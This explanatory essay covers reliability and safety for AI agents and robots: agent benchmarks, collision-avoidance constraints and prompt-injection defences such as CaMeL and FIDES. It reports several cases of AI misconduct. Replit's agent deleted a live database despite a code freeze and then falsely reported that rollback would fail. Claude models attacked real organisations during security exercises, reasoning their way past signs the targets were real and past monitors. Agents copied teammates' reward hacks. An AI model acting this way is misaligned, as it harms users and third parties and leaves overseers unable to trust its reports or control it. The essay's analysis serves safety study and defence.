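Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. If the refund agent reports 90% confidence in every decision and gets 90% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help the clerk decide which decisions to check. For that, the agent needs discrimination, which means higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The Brier score, based on the squared gap between confidence and result, improves with both.

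The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model did two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

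The agents attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers rephrased the instructions, changed the format of dates and data fields, and gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout. They also asked the agents to rate their confidence after each task and used another language model to look for broken constraints.

Agents' accuracy rose steadily across two years of releases, but their overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench, where the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

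Most agents handled timeouts and server errors well. Rephrased instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. This is a problem for businesses because customers phrase the same request in different ways, such as "end my plan" and "cancel my subscription".

Calibration improved markedly in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the Princeton University tracker succeeds 80% of the time but scores only 0.54 for discrimination, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Someone who used that agent's confidence to choose which decisions to check would do little better than chance.

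The newest models also broke fewer constraints. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare. However, language models did the grading, so these results depend partly on how reliable those graders are.

The main conclusion seems sound for the agents tested, but two benchmarks are a narrow sample, and each model used only one set of supporting software on each. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, so separate reliability scores would matter less if accuracy came close to 100%. They doubt this will happen soon on realistic tasks, partly because researchers keep writing harder ones. This argument is weaker for a company whose agent does the same fairly easy job every day.

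### A deleted database

The refunds on τ-bench are simulated, but agents have also done real damage. The fault may lie in the agent's instructions, in the boundary meant to limit its actions, or in its judgment.

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose tools create software from users' descriptions. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrote that the rollback function, which restores earlier data, would not work, but Lemkin later recovered the data.

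The instruction was clear and the agent's judgment was poor, but nothing in the system enforced the freeze, so the agent could still delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began to separate development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. None of these remedies required the agent to understand why deleting a customer's work is wrong.

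The false statement about the rollback is a separate problem, and perhaps a more serious one for unsupervised work. If Lemkin had believed it, the company might have given up on recoverable data. NDTV reported that Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. When nobody else checks the work, the agent's report may be the only evidence of what it did. The agent's explanation that it had panicked also calls for caution, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason had anything to do with the cause.

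### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. These exercises measure how well a model can attack computers and are supposed to run in a sealed environment with fictional targets. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic discovered the incidents afterwards by scanning stored transcripts.

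Here the instruction was at fault because it was wrong about internet access and did not specify which systems the exercise included. The boundary also failed, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. In July it had described the first three as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation.

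By September Anthropic had concluded that the models' judgment was also at fault. It identified "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify continuing, and "recklessness", in which it pursues the task even when doing so could cause harm. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped when it concluded that the systems were real, but usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran the episode.

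The best evidence for the new conclusion comes from rerunning the most serious incident with altered clues. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. If it had simply been misinformed, the clearer signs should have stopped it. In a simulated version of the exercise, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

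Anthropic was assessing its own products, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. Such behaviour also seems rare, since a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident of similar severity.

A rule to stop whenever it is unclear whether a system is part of the exercise would need no ethical terms. But a model that keeps finding reasons to think everything is simulated would not apply the rule even when the system was real. An ethical principle against harming outsiders would have the same problem, as it would have with Waymo's cars at the roadworks. Using a second AI system to check the first may not solve the problem either. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because that reasoning led them to conclude that the targets were simulated.

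### Cheating that spreads

Companies increasingly have agents work in teams and build on one another's results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when one member of a team cheats by reward hacking, which means earning a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid set programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. Vaid instructed every agent not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified.

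Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the automatic check had accepted the work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but the other OpenAI models and two small open models showed the same tendency.

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. An accepted cheat may influence other agents partly by suggesting that cheating is allowed and partly by showing them how to pass, and a rejected one still shows them the method. A warning from an honest teammate was more effective, but mainly if it came before the system had accepted the cheat.

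Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, no agent cheated. The experiments are also limited because Vaid usually planted the first cheat and used only programming problems that could not be solved honestly, which are presumably uncommon in ordinary work.

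The results are still a reason for caution about adding more agents to improve reliability. A majority vote among three agents helps only if they make errors independently, and they may not do so if they read one another's work.

The instruction in these experiments was clear, but most agents disregarded it once they had seen an accepted cheat. The automatic check did not stop them, because it accepted the work that the instructions forbade. Vaid recommends also requiring code to pass hidden tests before it is accepted, which is an ordinary engineering remedy.

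Judgment varied greatly between models. When it could see an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so better judgment can make up for a bad check. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain the variation, but the ranking of models may depend on the setting. In another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

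## How far can robots be kept safe by constraints that contain no ethical terms?

Most of the remedies for the robotaxi failures were limits on physical behaviour, such as staying put after a collision or stopping short of deep water. Companies and critics often proposed them only after something had gone wrong. Engineers can also set such limits in advance, and with some methods they can prove that a robot will not hit anything, as long as certain assumptions about its sensors, its brakes and the people nearby hold.

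### Safe distances on the road

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of driving constraints called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They want a car that never causes a crash, but accept that no car can be sure of avoiding every crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbours steer into it. They start from five common-sense rules, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind, and express each mathematically.

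For the first rule, they consider the worst case that a driver could reasonably expect. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may even be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes at a rate it can guarantee. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops without touching the front one. The smallest safe gap is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during it. The rear car's guaranteed braking is b, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car keeps moving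 forward as it slows.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 miles per hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and a maximum of 8 m/s² for the car in front. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

If the rear car can guarantee braking of 6 m/s², the third term drops to 36.75 and the gap to 22 metres.

If a car gets too close to the one in front, then after its response time it must brake at the guaranteed rate or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never run into the one in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving machines, to confirm the result for motion along the road.

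The result depends heavily on the numbers that people put in. If the rear car had to allow for the car in front stopping instantly, it would need a gap of 65 metres, which is impractical in traffic. The 22-metre gap is based on the lead car braking at 8 m/s², and if that car braked at 10 instead, the gap could be five metres too short. The car needs only the numbers, but people have to choose them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the values, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line they draw between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts.

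### Safe distances from people

Factories apply similar reasoning to robots that work near people. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), part of the ISO 10218 standard for industrial robots, includes requirements for applications that people and robots share. One method is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must always be able to stop before a person reaches it. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 revision moved the distance formulas from a separate technical specification into a normative annex, so anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow them.

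With the variables that *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) lists, a simplified version of the minimum distance is

S = vₕ(T + v/a) + vT + v²/2a + C

where vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot, v is the robot's speed towards the person, T is the system's reaction time, a is the robot's deceleration and C is an allowance for sensor error. The first term is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped. The next two are how far the robot travels.

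A robot arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and slows at 5 m/s² must stay at least 78 centimetres from a person walking at 1.6 m/s, including 10 centimetres for sensor error. If the arm slows to 0.25 m/s, 37 centimetres is enough, so it can keep working near the person. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a laser scanner monitors two zones, one inside the other. The robot runs at full speed while the outer zone is clear, slows steadily as a person approaches and stops if they enter the inner zone.

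Another method, power and force limiting, allows contact but caps the robot's speed so that a collision would transfer too little energy to injure the body part the robot hits.

Cautious assumptions slow robots down. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, note that standard separation systems assume people walk at a constant speed, so robots often stop unnecessarily. They used people's measured acceleration to predict how close a person would come. They tried two ways of applying the prediction, and the one that mostly adjusted the robot's speed strayed 63% less from the planned path than the one that made large evasive movements.

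These methods suit a robot that stops quickly and predictably, which a two-legged humanoid cannot do. If it takes two seconds to crouch, a person walking towards it covers 3.2 metres in that time, not counting the robot's own movement. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the stopping time also varies with the robot's balance controller and its point in the stride. The study could therefore give only a distance based on the worst stopping time measured, not a certified distance.

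The first part of ISO 10218 also excludes household products and service robots in places open to the public, according to ISO. It would not cover the imaginary delivery robot on the pavement or in the home.

### Control barrier functions

A robot arm can hit things with its gripper, wrist or elbow, and from any direction, so engineers need something more general than a following distance. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain one widely used method. The engineer writes a function h(x) of the robot's state x, which typically includes its position and speed. The safe set consists of all states in which

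h(x) ≥ 0

A robot that starts in this set will stay in it if its commands always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where α is a positive number chosen by the engineer. The condition lets h fall quickly when the robot is far from danger, more slowly as h approaches zero, and not at all once h reaches zero.

If the delivery robot must stay half a metre from a pillar, h is its distance from the pillar minus 0.5 metres. With α set to 1 per second, a robot 1.5 metres from the pillar has h = 1 and may approach at up to 1 m/s. At 0.7 metres, h = 0.2 and the limit is 0.2 m/s. If someone pushes the robot to within 0.4 metres, h becomes negative and the condition requires the robot to back away.

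Engineers can use this condition as a filter on another controller. If the controller asks for a command u₀, the filter finds the command u that

minimises ‖u − u₀‖² while satisfying dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

The filter leaves the route planner's command unchanged if it is safe, and otherwise replaces it with the closest safe command. For example, if the robot is 1.5 metres from the pillar and the planner commands it to move at 1.5 m/s towards the pillar and 0.4 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the speed towards the pillar to 1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed alone.

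This example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but nothing can save it, since even with good brakes it would need about 125 metres to stop. The safe set has to exclude such states. For a car at distance d from the wall with speed v and braking b, a suitable function is

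h = d − v²/2b

which is positive only if the car can still stop in time. Finding a function like this is easy for one car and one wall, but can be very hard for a machine with many joints in a crowded room.

### Simple controllers that override complex ones

Such filters are one form of runtime assurance, in which a simple, well-tested mechanism overrides a complicated controller when safety requires it. The main controller may be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 fighter during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page from the aircraft's maker, credits the system with saving 13 pilots.

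The system did not depend on why the pilot wasn't pulling up, and it would work the same way if a neural network were flying. Hobbs and colleagues see this as the main attraction of runtime assurance, because proving that the safety mechanism works does not get harder as the main controller becomes more complicated. Engineers can also retrain the main controller without repeating the proof. This is useful for robots that learn, since *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as still out of reach.

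*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the classic Simplex architecture, which has three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested the architecture on a mobile robot following a path. The robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults and when its main controller had learned by imitating examples.

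The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover, so a safe controller with limited abilities leaves the main one little room to work. Jäger and colleagues note a different drawback of filters, which can make commands jump rapidly back and forth.

Shielding applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and sometimes dangerous error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) place a "shield" either before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces any unsafe choice. They compute the shield in advance from a simplified model of the environment and a safety rule written in a notation called temporal logic. The computation treats the environment as an opponent and rules out every state from which that opponent could force the agent to break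 the rule. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake while it can still stop before the edge. The model can be crude, but it must allow for everything the real environment might do.

### Results with learned robot controllers

Many new robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Their training doesn't guarantee that they will avoid obstacles. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, added a control barrier filter to one such model, π0.5, without retraining it. The filter covers the whole arm and anything the arm is holding. In 1,600 simulated runs of household-style tasks with obstacles, they compared it with VLSA, an earlier filter that protects only the end of the arm.

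| Controller | Avoided collisions | Completed the task | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| VLSA (end of the arm) | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA (whole arm and held object) | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Both filters made the robot much safer. It also completed more tasks, partly because some collisions had been ending tasks early. With VLPSA, the robot had about a third as many collisions as with VLSA but completed fewer tasks. Collision avoidance fell sharply, to 76.7%, when Wilkinson and colleagues left the held object out of the filter.

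In tasks that varied which object the robot had to fetch, VLPSA lowered the completion rate from 49.5% to 39.0%. Sometimes the model kept reaching for an object that the filter stopped it from touching. A filter can block a bad movement but cannot supply a better plan. Its corrections can also put the robot in positions that its training hardly covered, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out. Braking along the planned path avoids that problem but cannot get the robot round an obstacle, so the study used a model trained on demonstrations that reach the same goal by different routes.

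Moving obstacles are harder. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, protected the gripper, wrist and forearm of a simulated arm and tracked the hazard by camera. The filter reduced collisions from 65.6% of runs to 27.3%. A real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. Wilkinson and colleagues also tested their filter on a real arm, which twice put a banana in a bowl without a collision while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way.

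These are large improvements from adding geometry to models that had learned nothing about safety. But even in the better of the two simulated results, the robot still collided in about one run in eleven, in tests designed to provoke collisions. A robot with that record could work where a collision would only break replaceable dishes, but it would not be safe enough to work around children.

### What the guarantees assume

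In principle, a filter that covers the whole arm and detects every obstacle should prevent all collisions. The simulated collisions that remained with VLPSA had several causes, including obstacles that the cameras never detected and objects that slipped in the gripper. Both violated an assumption behind the guarantee, and these assumptions differ between methods.

| Method | Sensing | Physics | Other people |
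|---|---|---|---|
| Following distance | The car measures the gap and both speeds correctly | Its brakes work as well as promised on this road | The driver ahead brakes no harder than expected |
| Separation monitoring | The scanner detects everyone who approaches | The robot stops as fast as it did in tests | Nobody approaches faster than expected |
| Control barrier function | The robot knows where every obstacle is, within a known error | The model of how commands change its motion is accurate | Nobody moves too fast for it to respond |
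| Backup controller or shield | The monitor detects danger in time | The backup can recover from the current state | Nobody does anything that the model leaves out |

Engineers can allow for some error by adding a margin. If a sensor may misjudge distances by ten centimetres, the robot can stay ten centimetres further away. But a margin does not protect a person the robot has failed to detect. The Cruise robotaxi had lost track of the pedestrian before it dragged her, so it could not have applied a rule about keeping a distance from pedestrians. Perception is probably the weakest part of these guarantees, because it usually relies on learned models that nobody can fully verify.

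The assumptions about other people can also fail. Under the rules of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car with a green light may assume that a pedestrian waiting at a red light will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible for the crash. Without some such assumption, traffic would have to crawl past every pavement. But the assumption is much less safe for a toddler than for an adult. If the car can recognise small children, designers could have it use more cautious numbers near them.

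### Harms that are hard to measure

All of these methods need somebody to define harm in quantities the robot can measure, such as distance, speed and force. This works well for collisions. Mykel Kochenderfer, who designs aircraft safety systems, says in Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025) that aviation defines safety physically, as avoiding "metal hitting metal", but that other AI systems need different definitions.

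A household robot needs both kinds. A filter could stop its arm from hitting a child, but it would not stop the robot from handing the child a bottle of bleach, because every distance, speed and force would be within its limits. A designer could add a rule against giving cleaning products to children, and that rule would contain no ethical term. But the robot would have to recognise the bleach and the child, and somebody would have to think of the rule and similar ones for medicines, knives and hot drinks.

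Even a collision filter has to distinguish wanted from unwanted contact, or the robot could never pick anything up. Wilkinson and colleagues delete the target object from the robot's map of obstacles. In Agarwal's system, a vision-language model identifies the object to avoid in the scene before the task begins. If it identifies a cushion instead of the wine glass beside it, the filter will protect the cushion and not the glass.

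### When no action is safe

The methods also work only if a safe action exists at every moment. A pilotless aircraft can often circle and a warehouse robot can usually stop, but stopping may make a robotaxi block an ambulance or a humanoid fall over. A fast-moving obstacle can also leave a robot arm with no command that avoids it. In Agarwal's system, the arm then carries out its original command unfiltered. That is acceptable in a small research arm, but a heavier robot would need a better fallback, such as braking as hard as it can.

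Suppose a driverless car rounds a bend with one person in its lane and another on the verge. It cannot stop in time, so no command keeps both people safe. Braking hard helps both, but the car must also either stay in its lane or swerve onto the verge. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require a car to swerve if it can avoid a crash without breaking its duties to anyone else. Here it can't, so it brakes in its lane, even if swerving would have caused a much milder injury. This policy is defensible and makes the car more predictable. It also puts the duty not to create a new danger ahead of reducing total harm, which is a moral judgment the designers made in advance.

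A control barrier filter has no such policy built in. Its engineer could allow it to break constraints and have it choose the breach with the lowest penalty, but would then have to set a penalty for endangering each person. Equal penalties would give everyone's safety the same weight. A higher penalty for endangering pedestrians than passengers would shift risk onto the passengers. The software would contain only numbers, though some experimental planners make this kind of weighing explicit.

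The same choice comes up in ordinary driving. A car overtaking a cyclist can leave more room for the cyclist by moving closer to oncoming traffic. Minimum distances rule out positions that are too close to either, but they usually leave a strip of road in between. Each position in that strip divides the remaining risk differently between the cyclist and the people in the oncoming cars, and the constraints do not determine which position the car should take.

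## How far can software agents be kept safe by limiting what they can do?

Because a software agent has no body, engineers limit its access, money and data rather than its distance and speed, as they would for a robot. These limits are often easier to enforce than a robot's. A payment service receives the exact amount and account with every request, whereas a robot has to recognise a child from camera images. The service can also refuse a request whatever the agent's reasons for making it.

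The shop's refund agent handles 200 requests a day. It reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, issues refunds and writes replies. It could pay the wrong person, send one customer another customer's address, or give someone false information.

### Permissions and caps

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. The refund agent needs to read orders but not delete them. It needs to return money to the card that paid for an order, but never to any other account. With only this access, the agent can still refund somebody who doesn't deserve it, but it can't send the money to a stranger.

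The shop can also run the agent in an isolated environment that connects only to the mailbox, the order database and the refund service. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolation as safe but high-maintenance, because engineers must configure each new capability. Isolation also does not check what the agent sends through the permitted connections. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, an agent that is allowed to send email can still send sensitive data in a plausible message.

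Permissions can lose their limits as they pass between systems. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The system turns this into a credential that only establishes that the agent may send mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly but would deliver any message to anyone. The refund agent's mail service, or something in front of it, therefore has to check the recipient and the content too.

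Zhou and Zhang also argue that least privilege depends on which plan the agent chooses. The refund agent could translate a complaint from Polish itself, or it could send the complaint, including the customer's name and address, to an online translation service. Only the second plan needs permission to share customer data, so the task itself doesn't require it.

Spending caps limit the damage from mistakes that nobody predicted. If the agent may refund up to £50 per request, a fault that affects every request could cost £10,000 in a day. A shop that normally refunds about £3,000 a day could add a daily cap of £4,000, which would rarely block legitimate refunds and would limit the loss whatever the fault was.

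The cap has to cover all the agents together, since two agents capped at £4,000 each could spend £8,000. Zhou and Zhang propose that each agent reserve money from a shared budget before paying. The system checks the budget and reserves the money in one indivisible step, so two agents can't both claim the last £50.

Timeouts cause a similar problem. If the refund service doesn't respond, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and trying again might pay the customer twice. Ordinary software attaches a fixed identifier to each request so that the service can detect a repeat. But an agent may change its plan after a timeout and offer store credit instead, which would look like a new request. The shop would do better to attach the identifier to the customer's claim and keep the money reserved until it knows whether the first payment went through.

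### Staging and undoing changes

Engineers can have an agent propose changes that take effect only when a separate step applies them. The refund agent could queue its refunds until the evening. Forty refunds for the same kettle would stand out in the queue, even if each one looked normal when it came in.

Rollback helps with mistakes that get past other safeguards, as it did after Replit's agent deleted a database, but it works only on systems that the shop controls. The shop may get an overpayment back by asking the customer to return it, but it cannot recall an email that contained someone else's address. It therefore has to check outgoing messages before they are sent.

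### Asking a person first

The usual safeguard for irreversible actions is to ask a person first. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents can read logs freely and, by default, edit files within the user's project. They must ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The refund agent could likewise look up orders and pay refunds of up to £50 by itself, but ask a clerk about anything larger.

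Each approval should also apply to only one exact request. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a trusted program outside the agent carries out each action and refuses if any detail, such as the recipient, has changed since the approval.

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent that kept asking for permission. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

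Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic checker. The testers also had no work of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. Still, the decline over a session is hard to dismiss. Anthropic also found that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence because most of the commands were probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so people do object when a question seems worth their attention.

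The automatic checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It tests whether an action is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, and none of these criteria is an ethical category.

User review can fail for reasons besides habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for them to judge.

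In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether better approval prompts help. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the user sees no reason in the prompt to refuse.

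| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each version. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had good reason to be suspicious, and a clerk who sees one bad refund a month would probably do worse.

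Software agents should therefore ask for approval less often and show more information each time. They need a way to tell which actions a person should review, and the origin of the data behind an action is a useful guide.

### Keeping emails from giving orders

Anyone can write to the refund agent, so an email might contain a line telling it to forward other customers' records. The agent's language model may follow that line as if the shop had written it. Engineers call this prompt injection. Training makes models better at resisting it but does not guarantee that they will.

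CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, keeps such text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design, which would handle a refund as follows:

1. A planning model receives the shop's instruction and a description of the available tools, but never the email. It writes a short program that reads the email, extracts the order number, looks up the order, refunds it if it is less than 30 days old, and replies.
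2. A second model reads the email and returns the order number. It has no tools, so it can't pay or send anything.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records, for every value, where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, a policy written as ordinary code checks those records and allows or refuses the action.

A malicious line in the email can change the order number that the second model returns, but it can't add a step to the program. The policy has to guard against that change, for instance by blocking a refund unless the sender's address matches the one on the order.

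Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the bookkeeping more formally in a related Microsoft system called FIDES. Every piece of data carries a label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and lists its permitted readers. If the agent makes z out of x and y, then z is untrusted if either x or y is, and

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

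Suppose Ana and the shop's staff may read Ana's order, and Ben and the staff may read Ben's. Only the staff may read a summary of both. Before the agent sends a message, the policy checks that

recipients ⊆ readers(message)

so the summary can't go to Ana or Ben. Another policy allows consequential actions, such as payments, only when untrusted data has not influenced them.

Applied strictly, that second policy would block every refund, because every refund starts with a customer's email. FIDES lets designers make exceptions for answers that carry very little information. For example, the second model might answer only yes or no when asked whether the email requests a refund, so an attacker couldn't pass instructions through the answer. But Zhou and Zhang note that a yes or no can still decide something important. One wrong yes is enough to pay a refund, so the order still needs checking.

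### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 planted attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against agents with policy checks. But the checks had substantial drawbacks even without attacks.

| Tasks completed without attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
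|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

Stronger models lose less performance under these restrictions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with five models on 112 professional tasks divided among several agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers configured no data policies, so the drop came from the design itself, mainly from planning without seeing the data.

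In a separate test, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. But without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 had already resisted every attack, and only 1.5% had succeeded against Fable 5. CaMeL would therefore help the strongest models mainly against attacks cleverer than the benchmark's, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite large-scale testing in which some attacks worked against every leading model.

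All the attacks that still succeeded under CaMeL passed from one agent to another. An agent put text from an outside source into its instructions to a second agent, which treated the text as trusted. Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL, sends such text through a separate channel. It stopped all the attacks but reduced the share of tasks completed by about three more percentage points on average.

CaMeL does much worse when an agent can't plan ahead. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan after seeing what it finds, and CaMeL completed none of them. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are like this. *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that CaMeL needs detailed policies for each set of tools, so a careful installation might complete a few. A fixed plan suits routine refunds, but probably not an email from somebody who received a stranger's broken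 parcel at an old address. The shop could give that email to a clerk.

Several designs from 2026 try to reduce these drawbacks. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs, so it can reject a plan to pay before looking up the order, and ask the model for a better one. *ATrust* (2026) adjusts what it treats as trusted to suit the task, and reports a better balance of security and completed work than the other defences it tested. On AgentDojo, Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw cut successful attacks on a small model from 31.5% to 0.6%, while completed tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%.

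*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, a system built on FIDES that also addresses people approving actions out of habit. It tells the agent what the policies are so that the agent can plan around them. It can also ask a person to vouch for an email once instead of asking them to approve ten separate actions based on it. With one OpenAI model, PRUDENTIA needed about 19 approvals across AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 37 for FIDES, and completed nearly as many tasks.

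These guarantees hold only for what the tracking covers, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that it rarely covers everything. For example, if a clerk pastes a customer's text into the notes on an order, the shop's software may well label that text as trusted.

### Harms that pass every check

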